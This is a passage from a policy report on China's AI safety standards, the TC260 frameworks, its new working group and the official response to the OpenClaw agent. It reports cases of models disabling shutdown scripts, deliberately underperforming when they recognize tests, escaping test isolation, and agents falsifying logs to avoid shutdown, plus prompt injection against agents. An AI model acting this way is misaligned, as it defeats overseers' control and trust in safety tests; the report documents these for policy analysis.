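Providers must submit material such as their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they file, so AI Safety in China calls the recommended standard and its two companion standards "de facto requirements".

The company tests its own model or hires someone to do it. Under TC260-003, the company had to report whether the service met each provision and give evidence. It could use a different method if it proved that the method was equally effective. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part had to sign the report. The national standard drops these reporting rules and instead describes each check so that an outside assessor could follow it, listing the documents to request, staff to interview, samples to draw and results to expect.

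The company applies through the CAC's local office. The Guangzhou city government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains that the provincial office passes the application up to the national CAC, which publishes a filing number if it accepts. Local offices themselves register apps that only call a model someone has already filed. Neither version of the standard specifies how much of the company's testing is repeated by officials. The Interim Measures allow officials to inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data, annotation rules and algorithms.

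The number of filings has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August 2026. The latest totals are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
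|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. The latest 133 include three services that run on phones. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) identifies three such filings in September, from Honor, Xiaomi and the model developer StepFun.

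### What happens after a failure

Failing part of its own assessment does not automatically bar a company from filing. TC260-003 required the company to explain the failure, describe what it had already tried and set out a plan to meet the requirement. The overall conclusion then became "partially met", whether the company had failed one provision or nearly all of them. Neither version specifies how many failures the CAC tolerates. The CAC's notices count completed filings but leave out refusals, withdrawals and waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate how many applicants fail.

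After launch, a provider that discovers illegal output has to stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Regulators penalize breaches of the Interim Measures under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or set a deadline for correction. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

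App stores can also penalize companies commercially by removing their apps. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, reports that a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps on 31 July 2023. The store told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. It cited the older rules on deepfakes and similar content, because the Interim Measures were still two weeks from taking effect. The removals show that a company can lose its users without a formal penalty from the CAC, but they aren't evidence of how well the later test works. Compliance has also become easier to check, because applications must now display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

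### Risks the list leaves out

One sentence in the general provisions of TC260-003 mentioned catastrophic risks. It told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test questions or pass marks for these risks. AI Safety in China found that the later national standard omitted the sentence in both its draft and final versions.

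TC260 may have removed it because assessors can't score attention or caution. The committee has since addressed these risks in separate frameworks. The practical loss was small because there was no test for these risks, but the national standard now gives companies no reason to look for them before they file.

Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under a few of the 31 risks, such as danger to national security or to someone's health. A careful company might include questions about them in its question bank, but the standard does not require it to. Deception and self-replication fit the list even less well, because the test examines the content a model generates, not what it does when it has access to other software. The test does not apply to models that a developer uses only internally, although some loss-of-control scenarios begin with internal use.

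### Is it safety testing or content control?

Critics regard the standard mainly as a way to extend censorship to chatbots. CSET writes in its introduction to the 2024 version that many of the risks, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, are familiar internationally, while others, such as those concerning China's political system and history, are specific to "the tightly censored Chinese internet". The critics are right about the political risks. An accurate answer about a famine or a massacre can count as "harming the national image", so a model may score higher by becoming less truthful.

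Nearly all the risks on the list concern content, but political content does not make up most of the minimum number of questions. The standard requires at least 400 questions on the eight risks under socialist values and at least 450 on discrimination. Some of those eight risks concern content, such as terrorism or pornography, that has little to do with the party and that most governments also want to restrict.

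In *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, an article for ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise describes a related debate over whether regulators are putting "AI in chains" or giving it a "helping hand". Bit Wise notes that both sides have relied mostly on the text of the rules and less on how officials apply them. The argument about censorship has the same problem, since companies do not publish their question banks and outsiders can't see how much of the testing is political.

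The best argument on the other side is that the filing process has built capacity that China could use for other risks. Hundreds of companies have had to write test questions, sample their models' answers, train classifiers and retest after major updates, and the CAC could require more through the same procedure. Some people also work on both content and other risks. Both versions of the standard list a Yang Min among the main drafters, almost certainly the dean of computer science at Fudan University, which helped draft the standard. In 2025 his group published experiments on "evaluation faking", in which models behave more safely when they recognize a test. CAICT's benchmark also covers both, having begun with content and later added deception and loss of control.

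This argument is convincing for dangerous knowledge. TC260 could add questions about pathogens or malware to the bank that models must refuse, and companies could test their models on them with the staff and tools they already have. The pass mark would have to be much stricter, because a model that refuses 95% of requests for help with a weapon still helps one time in 20, and an attacker can keep asking. The experience is less useful for deception and self-replication, which a company can't test for by adding questions to a list.

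## TC260's risk frameworks and its AI safety working group

TC260 dropped catastrophic risks from its generative AI standard, but it has written about them at growing length elsewhere. Every September since 2024 it has published a new version of its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI risks and possible countermeasures. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, describes models that refuse to shut down, deceive their testers and break into outside systems. In March 2026 TC260 announced a working group, WG9, to write AI safety standards, but there is no sign so far of a finished standard that requires developers to test for any of these behaviours.

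### How TC260 works

TC260 formally belongs to the national standards system under the SAC, but the CAC steers its work on AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, even describe TC260 and CNCERT as organizations under the CAC. According to the official notice of version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the project. The notice names only two of the drafting bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's technical strength and the framework's yearly updates to keep its influence over AI governance.

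CESI houses TC260's secretariat, and working groups of member organizations prepare the texts. The public record of recent AI standards shows roughly these stages:

1. A working group discusses a proposed standard.
2. TC260 invites organizations to help draft it.
3. The drafters write a text, and TC260 publishes it for comment.
4. The SAC and the market regulator issue the revised text and set the date on which it takes effect.

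The generative AI standard took eleven months to go from public draft to final text, and it took effect six months later. TC260 also has a lighter instrument, the practice guide, which its secretariat organizes and issues itself.

TC260's draft *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a practice guide on using AI safely, lists 22 drafting organizations, starting with CESI. The others include information centres serving the health, education and emergency ministries, two of the largest state banks, CNCERT, and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi. The individual drafters overlap with the people who explain TC260's frameworks and run its working groups. The drafters include a Wang Zhiwei, almost certainly the division head at the CAC's support centre who later discussed version 3.0 with state media, and a Zhang Zhen, almost certainly the CNCERT official who became a vice-chair of WG9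 two months after the draft.

### Three versions of the framework

TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 at a forum of the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. Its stated purpose was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. Each later version kept the basic structure of pairing risks with countermeasures.

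| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Risks inherent in the technology and risks in its use | Adds derivative risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics | Same three classes, with separate headings for agents, embodied AI and cyberattacks |
| Misuse | Less detail on weapons than in 2.0 | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | Cyberattacks by unskilled people and malicious tampering with models |
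| Open models | No detailed discussion | Defects that spread to other models; criminals training malicious ones | Safeguards that users can remove and developers can't repair everywhere |
| Loss of control | A possible future danger | Human control over final decisions | Models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or escape test environments |
| Measures | Technical measures and safety guidelines | Adds risk grading, emergency stops and a call for a safety assessment system | Adds regulatory sandboxes and a risk management framework for agents |

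TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives the reason for the update in its preface: AI has gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so a software fault can now do damage in the physical world. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, similarly describes the change in version 3.0 as a move towards agents and robots that carry out tasks, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews.

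#### Weapons and cyberattacks

Version 2.0 acknowledged that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge, in what Sheehan and Singer call perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed statement of the point. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might obtain knowledge of weapons through models that search outside documents while composing an answer. One of its countermeasures was to exclude from training sensitive data on missiles and on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

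That measure is specific enough for a company to act on, but it doesn't address the danger very well, because a model trained without a dangerous document can still retrieve it if it is among the documents the model searches. TC260 would also have to define which data are sensitive and how much may remain in a training set. The generative AI standard already sets such limits for other bad content, but nobody has yet set them for weapons.

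Version 3.0 has a separate heading for damage to cybersecurity. TC260 expects AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language. It also expects defences based on fixed rules and known malware samples to fail structurally, because automated attackers can change tactics. The third danger is that an agent with a legitimate task could overstep the rules, decide on its own to attack a system in its way, and in severe cases cause a large incident without warning.

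#### Open models

According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. TC260 warned that a defect in a base model can spread to everything built on it, and that open weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The only countermeasure it proposed was for developers or assessors to look harder at how defects spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

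In version 3.0, TC260 describes the weaknesses of open models more precisely. Users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer cannot patch every copy. But the same paragraph also lists the faults of closed models: the vendor alone designs the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. Both criticisms are fair. Listing them together also suits China's open-model developers, because it presents openness as one design choice among others, each with its own defects.

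#### Loss of control

Much of version 2.0's discussion of loss of control concerned principles. In an appendix on trustworthy AI, TC260 put human control first and called for people to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. It suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the version's most important updates.

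A year later TC260 could point to specific behaviour. Version 3.0 has a new item for models that depart from expected behaviour. To complete a task, such a model might acquire system permissions or outside resources without authorization, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text gives three kinds of case, based on industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the script that was meant to shut them down.
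- Some noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke through its isolation and entered real systems outside.

TC260 names neither the models nor the reports, so readers can't judge how common the behaviour is or what prompted it. Still, the drafters sensibly conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to control a system, interrupt it and trust the results of safety tests. The last problem also affects TC260's own standard, because a company that asks a chatbot 1,000 questions before filing learns little if the model recognizes the test and behaves better during it.

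The preface describes a self-accelerating trend in which models improve themselves, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress might exceed what people can foresee and control. Outlook India's September 2026 article *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the Chinese framework also recognizes that advanced AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power.

Some of this language came from a speech by Xi. One of the five principles in version 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Xi had listed the same four tasks in Shanghai two months earlier. TC260 quickly turned his speech into its own text, so the principle is weaker evidence of what the technical experts would have written on their own. The box on shutdown and deception is better evidence, because Xi's speech contained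 nothing so specific.

#### Risks that other countries classify differently

The classes also include risks that a foreign safety institute would leave out. Under inherent safety risks, version 3.0 lists the danger that certain countries might use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. OhmyNews considers this the most noteworthy clause in the document. It reports that the risks also include cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security, and that the appendix on trustworthy AI covers respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Controls on chip exports threaten the supply of computing power, so they can be an *anquan* issue in the sense of security, but they have little to do with whether an AI system is safe to use. Listing both kinds of risk under one heading makes it harder to tell which ones TC260 wants addressed first.

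#### What the latest version proposes

Part of version 3.0 is meant to make experiments easier through regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let companies try a product under supervision and tolerate some mistakes. OhmyNews reports that TC260 envisages entry criteria for each sector and conditions under which a company would not be held liable. Under the appendix on agents, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk actions. When an agent is retired, the operator withdraws its credentials and ends any processes still running.

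The drafters envisage testing that goes beyond the self-assessment a company now carries out before a filing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the evaluation system combines a company's own assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official in the CAC's support centre, told the same broadcaster that routine professional testing still falls short in three areas: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. The first two shortfalls persist even though the generative AI standard already covers training data and calls for regular inspection for backdoors.

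### Five levels and three criteria

The grading of risks, introduced in version 2.0, is the part of the framework most clearly designed for regulators. It has five levels, and a system's level depends on three criteria:

- how intelligent the system is
- what people use it for
- how widely they use it

OhmyNews describes the five levels as new in version 3.0, but the grading system dates from 2025. Version 3.0 keeps the three criteria and calls for countermeasures that match the grade.

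A product that plans drug doses in hundreds of hospitals and can change them without asking would get a higher grade on use and scale than one that corrects spelling for a small office, even if both were built on the same language model. It would probably also get a higher grade on intelligence, since it acts on its own. A health regulator could then require human approval of each dose for products with that grade, while the spelling tool would need little more than ordinary care. TC260 leaves such details to sector regulators, whom it asks to adapt the system to their own fields. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme fairly general and a bit bureaucratic.

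TC260's criteria imply a different view of severe risk from CAICT's. In its November 2025 ranking, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority, partly because the technology was immature. TC260's scheme raises a system's grade for greater capability and does not lower it for immaturity. However, two of the three criteria concern how people deploy a system. A very capable model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory might therefore get a modest grade, because it has few users and perhaps no application in the usual sense. The generative AI standard has the same gap in its treatment of internal use.

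### From framework to standards

In January 2025, four months after its first framework, TC260 released a draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), a blueprint of existing and planned standards for carrying out the framework. Concordia AI noted at the time that the plans included frontier risks. The blueprint's standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force within nine months.

On 22 September 2025 TC260 issued practice guidelines on emergency response, a subject also raised in the framework. The guidelines explain how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but AI Safety in China found that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. A company could presumably use the same procedure if an agent escaped from a test, since it would still have to judge the severity, contain the damage and report the incident. But an agent that resists shutdown requires preparations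 that an ordinary data leak does not, such as a way to cut off its computing power from outside.

Three days later, and ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. By the following April the subject was still on a list of future work. WG9's priorities for 2026, which TC260 published on 4 April, were:

- classification and grading of AI application security
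- assessment of how mature an organization's AI security capabilities are
- services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

None of the six is devoted to weapons, deception or loss of control, though agent safety and guardrails could cover parts of these subjects. A guardrail standard might include a test of whether a filter blocks instructions for making a pathogen, and an agent standard might include a test of whether an agent stops when told to. TC260 later published a 90-page study of agents that lists 11 threats and matching measures. AI Safety in China found that the study dealt mainly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but the study also covered limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

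WG9 discussed 16 proposed national standards at its second plenary meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organizations attended. The proposals still have to go through drafting, public comment and approval. If they moved at the pace of the generative AI standard, few would take effect before late 2027.

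As of April 2026, TC260 had not updated its Standards System blueprint, even for version 2.0 of the framework. AI Safety in China had expected a revision to be among WG9's first tasks, since the group's mandate includes proposing a standards system. A revision would show more about TC260's intentions than the frameworks do, because it would have to name the document that will deal with each risk, not just list the risks.

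### Who runs WG9

TC260 announced WG9 on 20 March 2026 and began recruiting member organizations, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reported. Until then a special group on emerging technologies had done most of the AI safety work alongside other subjects such as quantum computing. WG9's five leaders come from different parts of the state:

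| Position | Person | Institution | Interest it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research on frontier risk, and model development |
| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT | Monitoring of cyber threats, for the CAC |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | Product testing and industrial policy, for MIIT |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | Policing, including online fraud |
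| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Security testing of technology products |

Foreign researchers have long linked the evaluation centre to the Ministry of State Security. If they are right, both the police and the intelligence service help decide what counts as safe AI. No company holds one of the five posts, although companies make up much of TC260's drafting teams. Wei's seat is also a gain for CAICT, which was not among the drafters of the generative AI standard. MIIT and the CAC now both have institutes in the working group, which could reduce the overlap between their tests or bring their rivalry into the group.

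Zhou's appointment is the most promising sign that WG9 will work on frontier risks. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for international cooperation, possibly including a system for countries to recognize one another's test results. Among the Chinese institutions leading WG9, only his laboratory has published detailed tests for self-replication and deception and named the models it tested.

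The appointment also creates a conflict of interest. The laboratory develops AI models that future standards may cover, and in July it presented its Safety Capability Maturity Model, on a subject that WG9 had put on its list in April. A standard based on the maturity model would give the laboratory an advantage over other developers and testers, although it may also be the best qualified body to draft a standard on that subject. Competitors at least have a chance to object at a plenary meeting with 200 organizations present.

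### An early signal or a statement without force

The frameworks have been good predictors of what TC260 works on next. Labelling went from a blueprint to rules in force within a year of the first framework, and grading became a proposed standard within two weeks of the second. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, which the US standards institute NIST began developing in 2021. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, had already suggested, based on the first framework, that frontier risks might enter later standards.

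The record is much weaker for severe risks. Content labels served the CAC's existing campaign against rumours and fraud, so the framework may have had little to do with their success. Two years after the first framework, a developer can meet TC260's finished standards without testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon, deceives its testers or resists shutdown. Version 3.0 makes innovation and development the top priority, and its passage on catastrophic risk calls for research into common norms rather than setting rules.

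Diplomacy may also explain the strong language. On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 was released, the foreign ministry's spokesman cited it when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Xi was about to meet President Trump. A government can use such a document to show that it takes the danger seriously without restricting its own companies. Sheehan and Singer considered this possibility for version 2.0 but judged that the framework was aimed mainly at a domestic audience, because TC260 launched it at a Chinese event and had already built standards on its predecessor. That is still the better reading of the series as a whole, since a document written mainly for foreigners would be unlikely to need nine pages on managing agents' permissions and credentials.

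Official opinion may be unsettled. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded in May 2026, thought that the government had put both misuse and loss of control on the agenda but had not made up its mind about them. Both subjects have since moved closer to regulation. Outlook India reports that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, and that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

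The frontier passages are most likely to become binding through the agent standard. TC260's description of a model that disables its own shutdown script would be easy to turn into a test. A tester would tell the agent to stop in the middle of a task, give it the means to prevent the shutdown, and record what it does. Deception would be harder to cover in a standard. A mandatory standard that required only access controls and activity logs would make agents safer in everyday use, but addressing the dangers in TC260's box would remain voluntary.

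## The response to OpenClaw in 2026

The plan for a mandatory agent standard became public a few weeks after the AI agent OpenClaw alarmed many of China's cybersecurity bodies. MIIT first warned about OpenClaw through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026. CNCERT, AIIA and several other bodies published their own warnings in March, and TC260 issued a final guide to using agents on 1 July. Most of their advice concerns ordinary computer security, but some of the recommended controls would also restrain an agent that ignored its instructions.

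### What OpenClaw does and why it caused alarm

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that lets a language model act on a user's computer and accounts. The user sends a request through a chat app, and the model breaks the task into steps and carries them out by running commands, changing files, operating a browser or sending email. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from a Singapore government agency, dates the software's release to November 2025. Chinese users call OpenClaw "lobster" after its logo.

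The program needs extensive permissions to do all this, but its early default settings let anyone who found an installation online operate it. Older versions accepted connections from any network, according to a Chinese university's notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*. A University of Chinese Academy of Sciences checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, adds that OpenClaw did not ask for a password by default and stored the keys to users' AI services as plain text.

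Another Chinese college's notice, *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示*, cites at least 110 vulnerabilities disclosed by 28 February and over 135,000 installations visible from the public internet. The first notice puts the number of visible installations at more than 340,000. Both installation counts are worldwide and may use different methods, so they don't show how fast exposure was growing in China.

The combination of weak settings and fast adoption worried Chinese authorities. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the large domestic cloud platforms all offered one-click installation of OpenClaw. *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (MLex, 2026) reported that local governments, companies and individuals were adopting it. Some users paid strangers to set it up, which gave the strangers a chance to install malware.

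### From the first warning to a finished guide

| Date in 2026 | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | MIIT's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) | Warned of cyberattacks and data leaks through badly configured installations |
| 10 March | CNCERT | Issued an alert about "extremely fragile" default settings |
| 11 March | NVDB | Published "six dos and six don'ts" |
| 12 March | AIIA | Published its own risk notice |
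| 13 March | National centre for network and information security notifications | Issued a risk warning |
| Second half of March | Ministry of State Security | Published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" |
| 22 March | CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China | Advised users, companies, cloud providers and developers |
| 31 March | TC260 | Presented a technical report on agents |
| By April | TC260 | Published a draft practice guide on OpenClaw and similar agents |
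| 10 April | AIIA | Released a guide to managing deployment risks |
| 1 July | TC260 | Issued a final practice guide on agents in general |

CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel, reported that the NVDB's February warning was about default or improper settings. According to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which relays a Reuters report, MIIT asked organizations to check whether their installations were reachable from the internet and to control who could log in. The warning did not ban OpenClaw, and it did little to slow adoption, since MLex was describing a nationwide "frenzy" five weeks later.

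CNCERT's warning gave more detail on how an agent can fail. According to AI Safety in China, it covered prompt injection through web pages, misread instructions, malicious plug-ins and known vulnerabilities. Liao and Chen (2026) reported in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* that CNCERT was concerned an intruder could easily take over the whole computer.

The state security ministry added the concern that people could use OpenClaw to spread misinformation. Its manual and CNCERT's warning both spread widely online. The phrase "safe lobster farming manual" drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the warning more than 100,000 times.

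### Who did what

The institutions divided some of the work sensibly. CAICT and researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University looked for flaws, disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. The Beijing AI Safety Institute released a tool for auditing installations. The NVDB, CNCERT and the state security ministry warned the public, and TC260 turned the advice into a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw.

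AIIA focused on cloud providers. AI Safety in China reported that the alliance was collecting their best practices and testing their security, but gave no results and named no companies. Cloud providers are a good place to start because a provider that fixes its one-click installation protects every later customer, while a public warning works only if each user changes the settings.

AIIA also had experience with agents, having collected safety commitments from 13 companies just before the alarm. But the companies it might test helped write its advice. CAICT leads the list of organizations that drafted AIIA's April guide, AIIA (2026). The others are Tencent Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. Tencent Cloud, Baidu and Huawei sell cloud services. They know the practical problems well, but they have an interest in advice that doesn't make agents expensive to run.

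The institutions' work overlapped most in their warnings and guides. Four bodies issued warnings on four consecutive days in March, and three guides followed within about a month. Much of the advice was the same. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) reported that the NVDB told users to install official updates, keep the program off the open internet and grant as few permissions as possible. AIIA's guide repeats the advice to limit permissions at every stage of deployment.

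Some repetition was useful, since a joke about lobsters reaches people who would never read a standards document. Three separate guides were harder to justify, because a company that wanted to install OpenClaw safely had to compare advice from CNCERT, TC260 and AIIA, even though CNCERT and CAICT both work within TC260. The overlap partly reflected divisions between ministries. AIIA asks companies to report vulnerabilities to an AI database run by MIIT, and its guide cites the NVDB's advice but not the alert CNCERT had issued a day earlier.

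### TC260's report on agents

TC260's 90-page report covers agents in general, not just OpenClaw. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) lists it as one of five technical reports on the programme of a TC260 meeting in Zhuhai on 31 March. The others dealt with smart driving, industrial robots with AI, 6G and satellite networks. In the foreword to the robot report, TC260's secretariat describes the series as a technical reference for future standards, so companies do not have to follow the reports.

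AI Safety in China reports that TC260 organizes the risks by four capabilities of an agent: perception, planning, memory and action. For example, an agent can read a web page with a hidden command, plan the wrong steps, store a false fact and rely on it later, or use a tool without permission.

The 11 threats that TC260 identifies across these capabilities include unauthorized use of tools and failures that cascade from one system to another. The drafters then propose eight new standards and give six of them priority for the next one to two years. A basic security framework comes first, and the priorities also cover:

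- security testing and evaluation
- connections between agents
- cooperation among several agents
- classification of agent applications by security

### One threat from description to countermeasure

One example is cascading failure, which AIIA's guide also covers, under the heading "intent deviation and cascading loss of control". AIIA points out that what a user says, what the model understands and what a tool does may all differ. If nobody checks an irreversible step, such as a deletion or a bank transfer, a small misunderstanding can quickly become a loss. The danger grows when several agents work together. An attacker who hijacks an agent with few permissions may use other agents' trust in it to reach more powerful ones.

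Suppose that an employee asks an agent to clear out old invoices, and it decides to delete the whole accounts folder. Under AIIA's guide, several controls should limit the damage:

1. Before launch, the provider restricts which folders the agent can change and isolates it from the rest of the computer.
2. The employer lists high-risk operations and decides who may approve them and for how long an approval lasts.
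3. The agent has to wait for a person's approval before it deletes important files.
4. If it starts behaving abnormally, an alarm alerts a security administrator, who can stop the agent, cancel its passwords and keys, and cut off the machine it runs on.
5. Afterwards, investigators reconstruct what happened from records that the company keeps for at least six months.

The first control is the most dependable because it doesn't require anyone to notice a mistake in time. Human approval is weaker because an employee who sees fifty requests a day will probably start approving them without reading, and may not realize that a harmless-looking script deletes files. AIIA recommends requiring approval only for high-risk operations, which helps, but the employer still has to guess in advance which operations those are.

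### Standards since the alarm

China was already drafting agent standards before OpenClaw became popular, including one on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. TC260's work has since produced these texts:

| Text | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security requirements for agent applications | Mandatory national standard | Project approved on 27 June |
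| Basic specification for agent security | National standard | Proposed in WG9 by April |
| Security requirements for agents' data processing | National standard | Proposed in TC260's data security group by April |
| Deployment and use of agents | Practice guide | Final version issued on 1 July |
| AI browsers; interaction between agents | Two practice guides | Drafts published on 29 July, with comments due by 12 August |

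The July guide seems to be the finished version of the spring draft, with a wider scope. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* described the draft as covering OpenClaw-class agents, while the final title refers to agents in general. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) reports that agents must pass a security assessment before use, though the guide, like all practice guides, is advisory. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) announced the two July drafts, which are addressed to companies that provide AI browsers, agents and tools.

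The mandatory standard that the CAC has proposed matters more. According to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), it would apply to agents that can use system or local tools, whether they run on phones, computers, wearable devices or in the cloud. It would place duties on manufacturers, developers and operators. Its subjects include the agent's identity and permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, blocking of abnormal behaviour and emergency shutdown.

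Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was still unclear, the technology was immature and binding rules could hold back innovation. The first objection is serious, because a narrow definition could leave out the next popular product and a broad one could cover any program that calls a language model. The SAC approved the project anyway. Its notice, 国家标准委 (2026), lists China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT as drafters, but not CAICT, despite its work on the vulnerability and on AIIA's guide.

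The drafters have 18 months, until about the end of 2027. That is the longest period for any of the 29 standards in the notice, which also covers products such as hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The agent standard is also the only one for which the notice requires an English version.

The system therefore produced advice quickly. TC260 finished its guide less than five months after the first warning, much faster than it had finished its generative AI standard. Binding requirements will take about two years from the first warning, even if the drafters keep to their schedule. Many users will have moved on to other agents by then, so it was a good decision to write the guide and the standard for agents in general.

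### When an agent acts against instructions

Most of the response treats an agent as vulnerable software. Closing a network port or setting a strong password keeps intruders out but does not affect the agent's own behavior. Even AIIA's phrase "cascading loss of control" refers to security failures rather than to an AI system resisting its operators. AIIA's glossary defines it as a chain of such failures that begins when one compromised part is used to reach others.

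The warnings about misread instructions also cover harm without an attacker, such as an agent deleting a user's email. TC260's report goes further with limits on agents' autonomy, which, according to AI Safety in China, reflect some concern about loss of human control. Restricted permissions and an external shutdown switch work whatever the cause of an agent's bad behaviour, as long as the agent can't change them.

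Research from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile shows why that condition matters. The researchers tested ten leading models on tasks that an agent could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved in more than 65% of cases. When a scenario indicated that an agent might be shut down, the agent could falsify its logs and hide errors to keep running. The researchers built the scenarios to force a bad choice, so the rates don't predict how often agents would misbehave in an office. But a company that relies on logs the agent can edit may not detect the misbehavior.

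AIIA's guide partly covers this by asking for logs that nobody can alter and by barring agents from sensitive settings. Monitors such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG might catch other cases. Neither AIIA's guide nor the published outline of the mandatory standard includes a test of whether agents resist shutdown. China Mobile is well placed to propose one because it is leading the drafting and its researchers have studied the problem.

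## CnAISDA: a network in place of a single safety institute

At least seven Chinese bodies responded to OpenClaw, and none was the obvious one for a foreign government to contact about the danger. Since February 2025, China has offered foreigners CnAISDA as its single contact on AI safety in general. Eight universities and institutes launched it in Paris as China's counterpart to an AI safety institute. It organizes meetings and presents itself as China's representative in talks with foreign institutes. It has no known staff or budget and does not test models. By late 2026 it was still outside the international network its counterparts had formed.

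### From Bletchley to Paris

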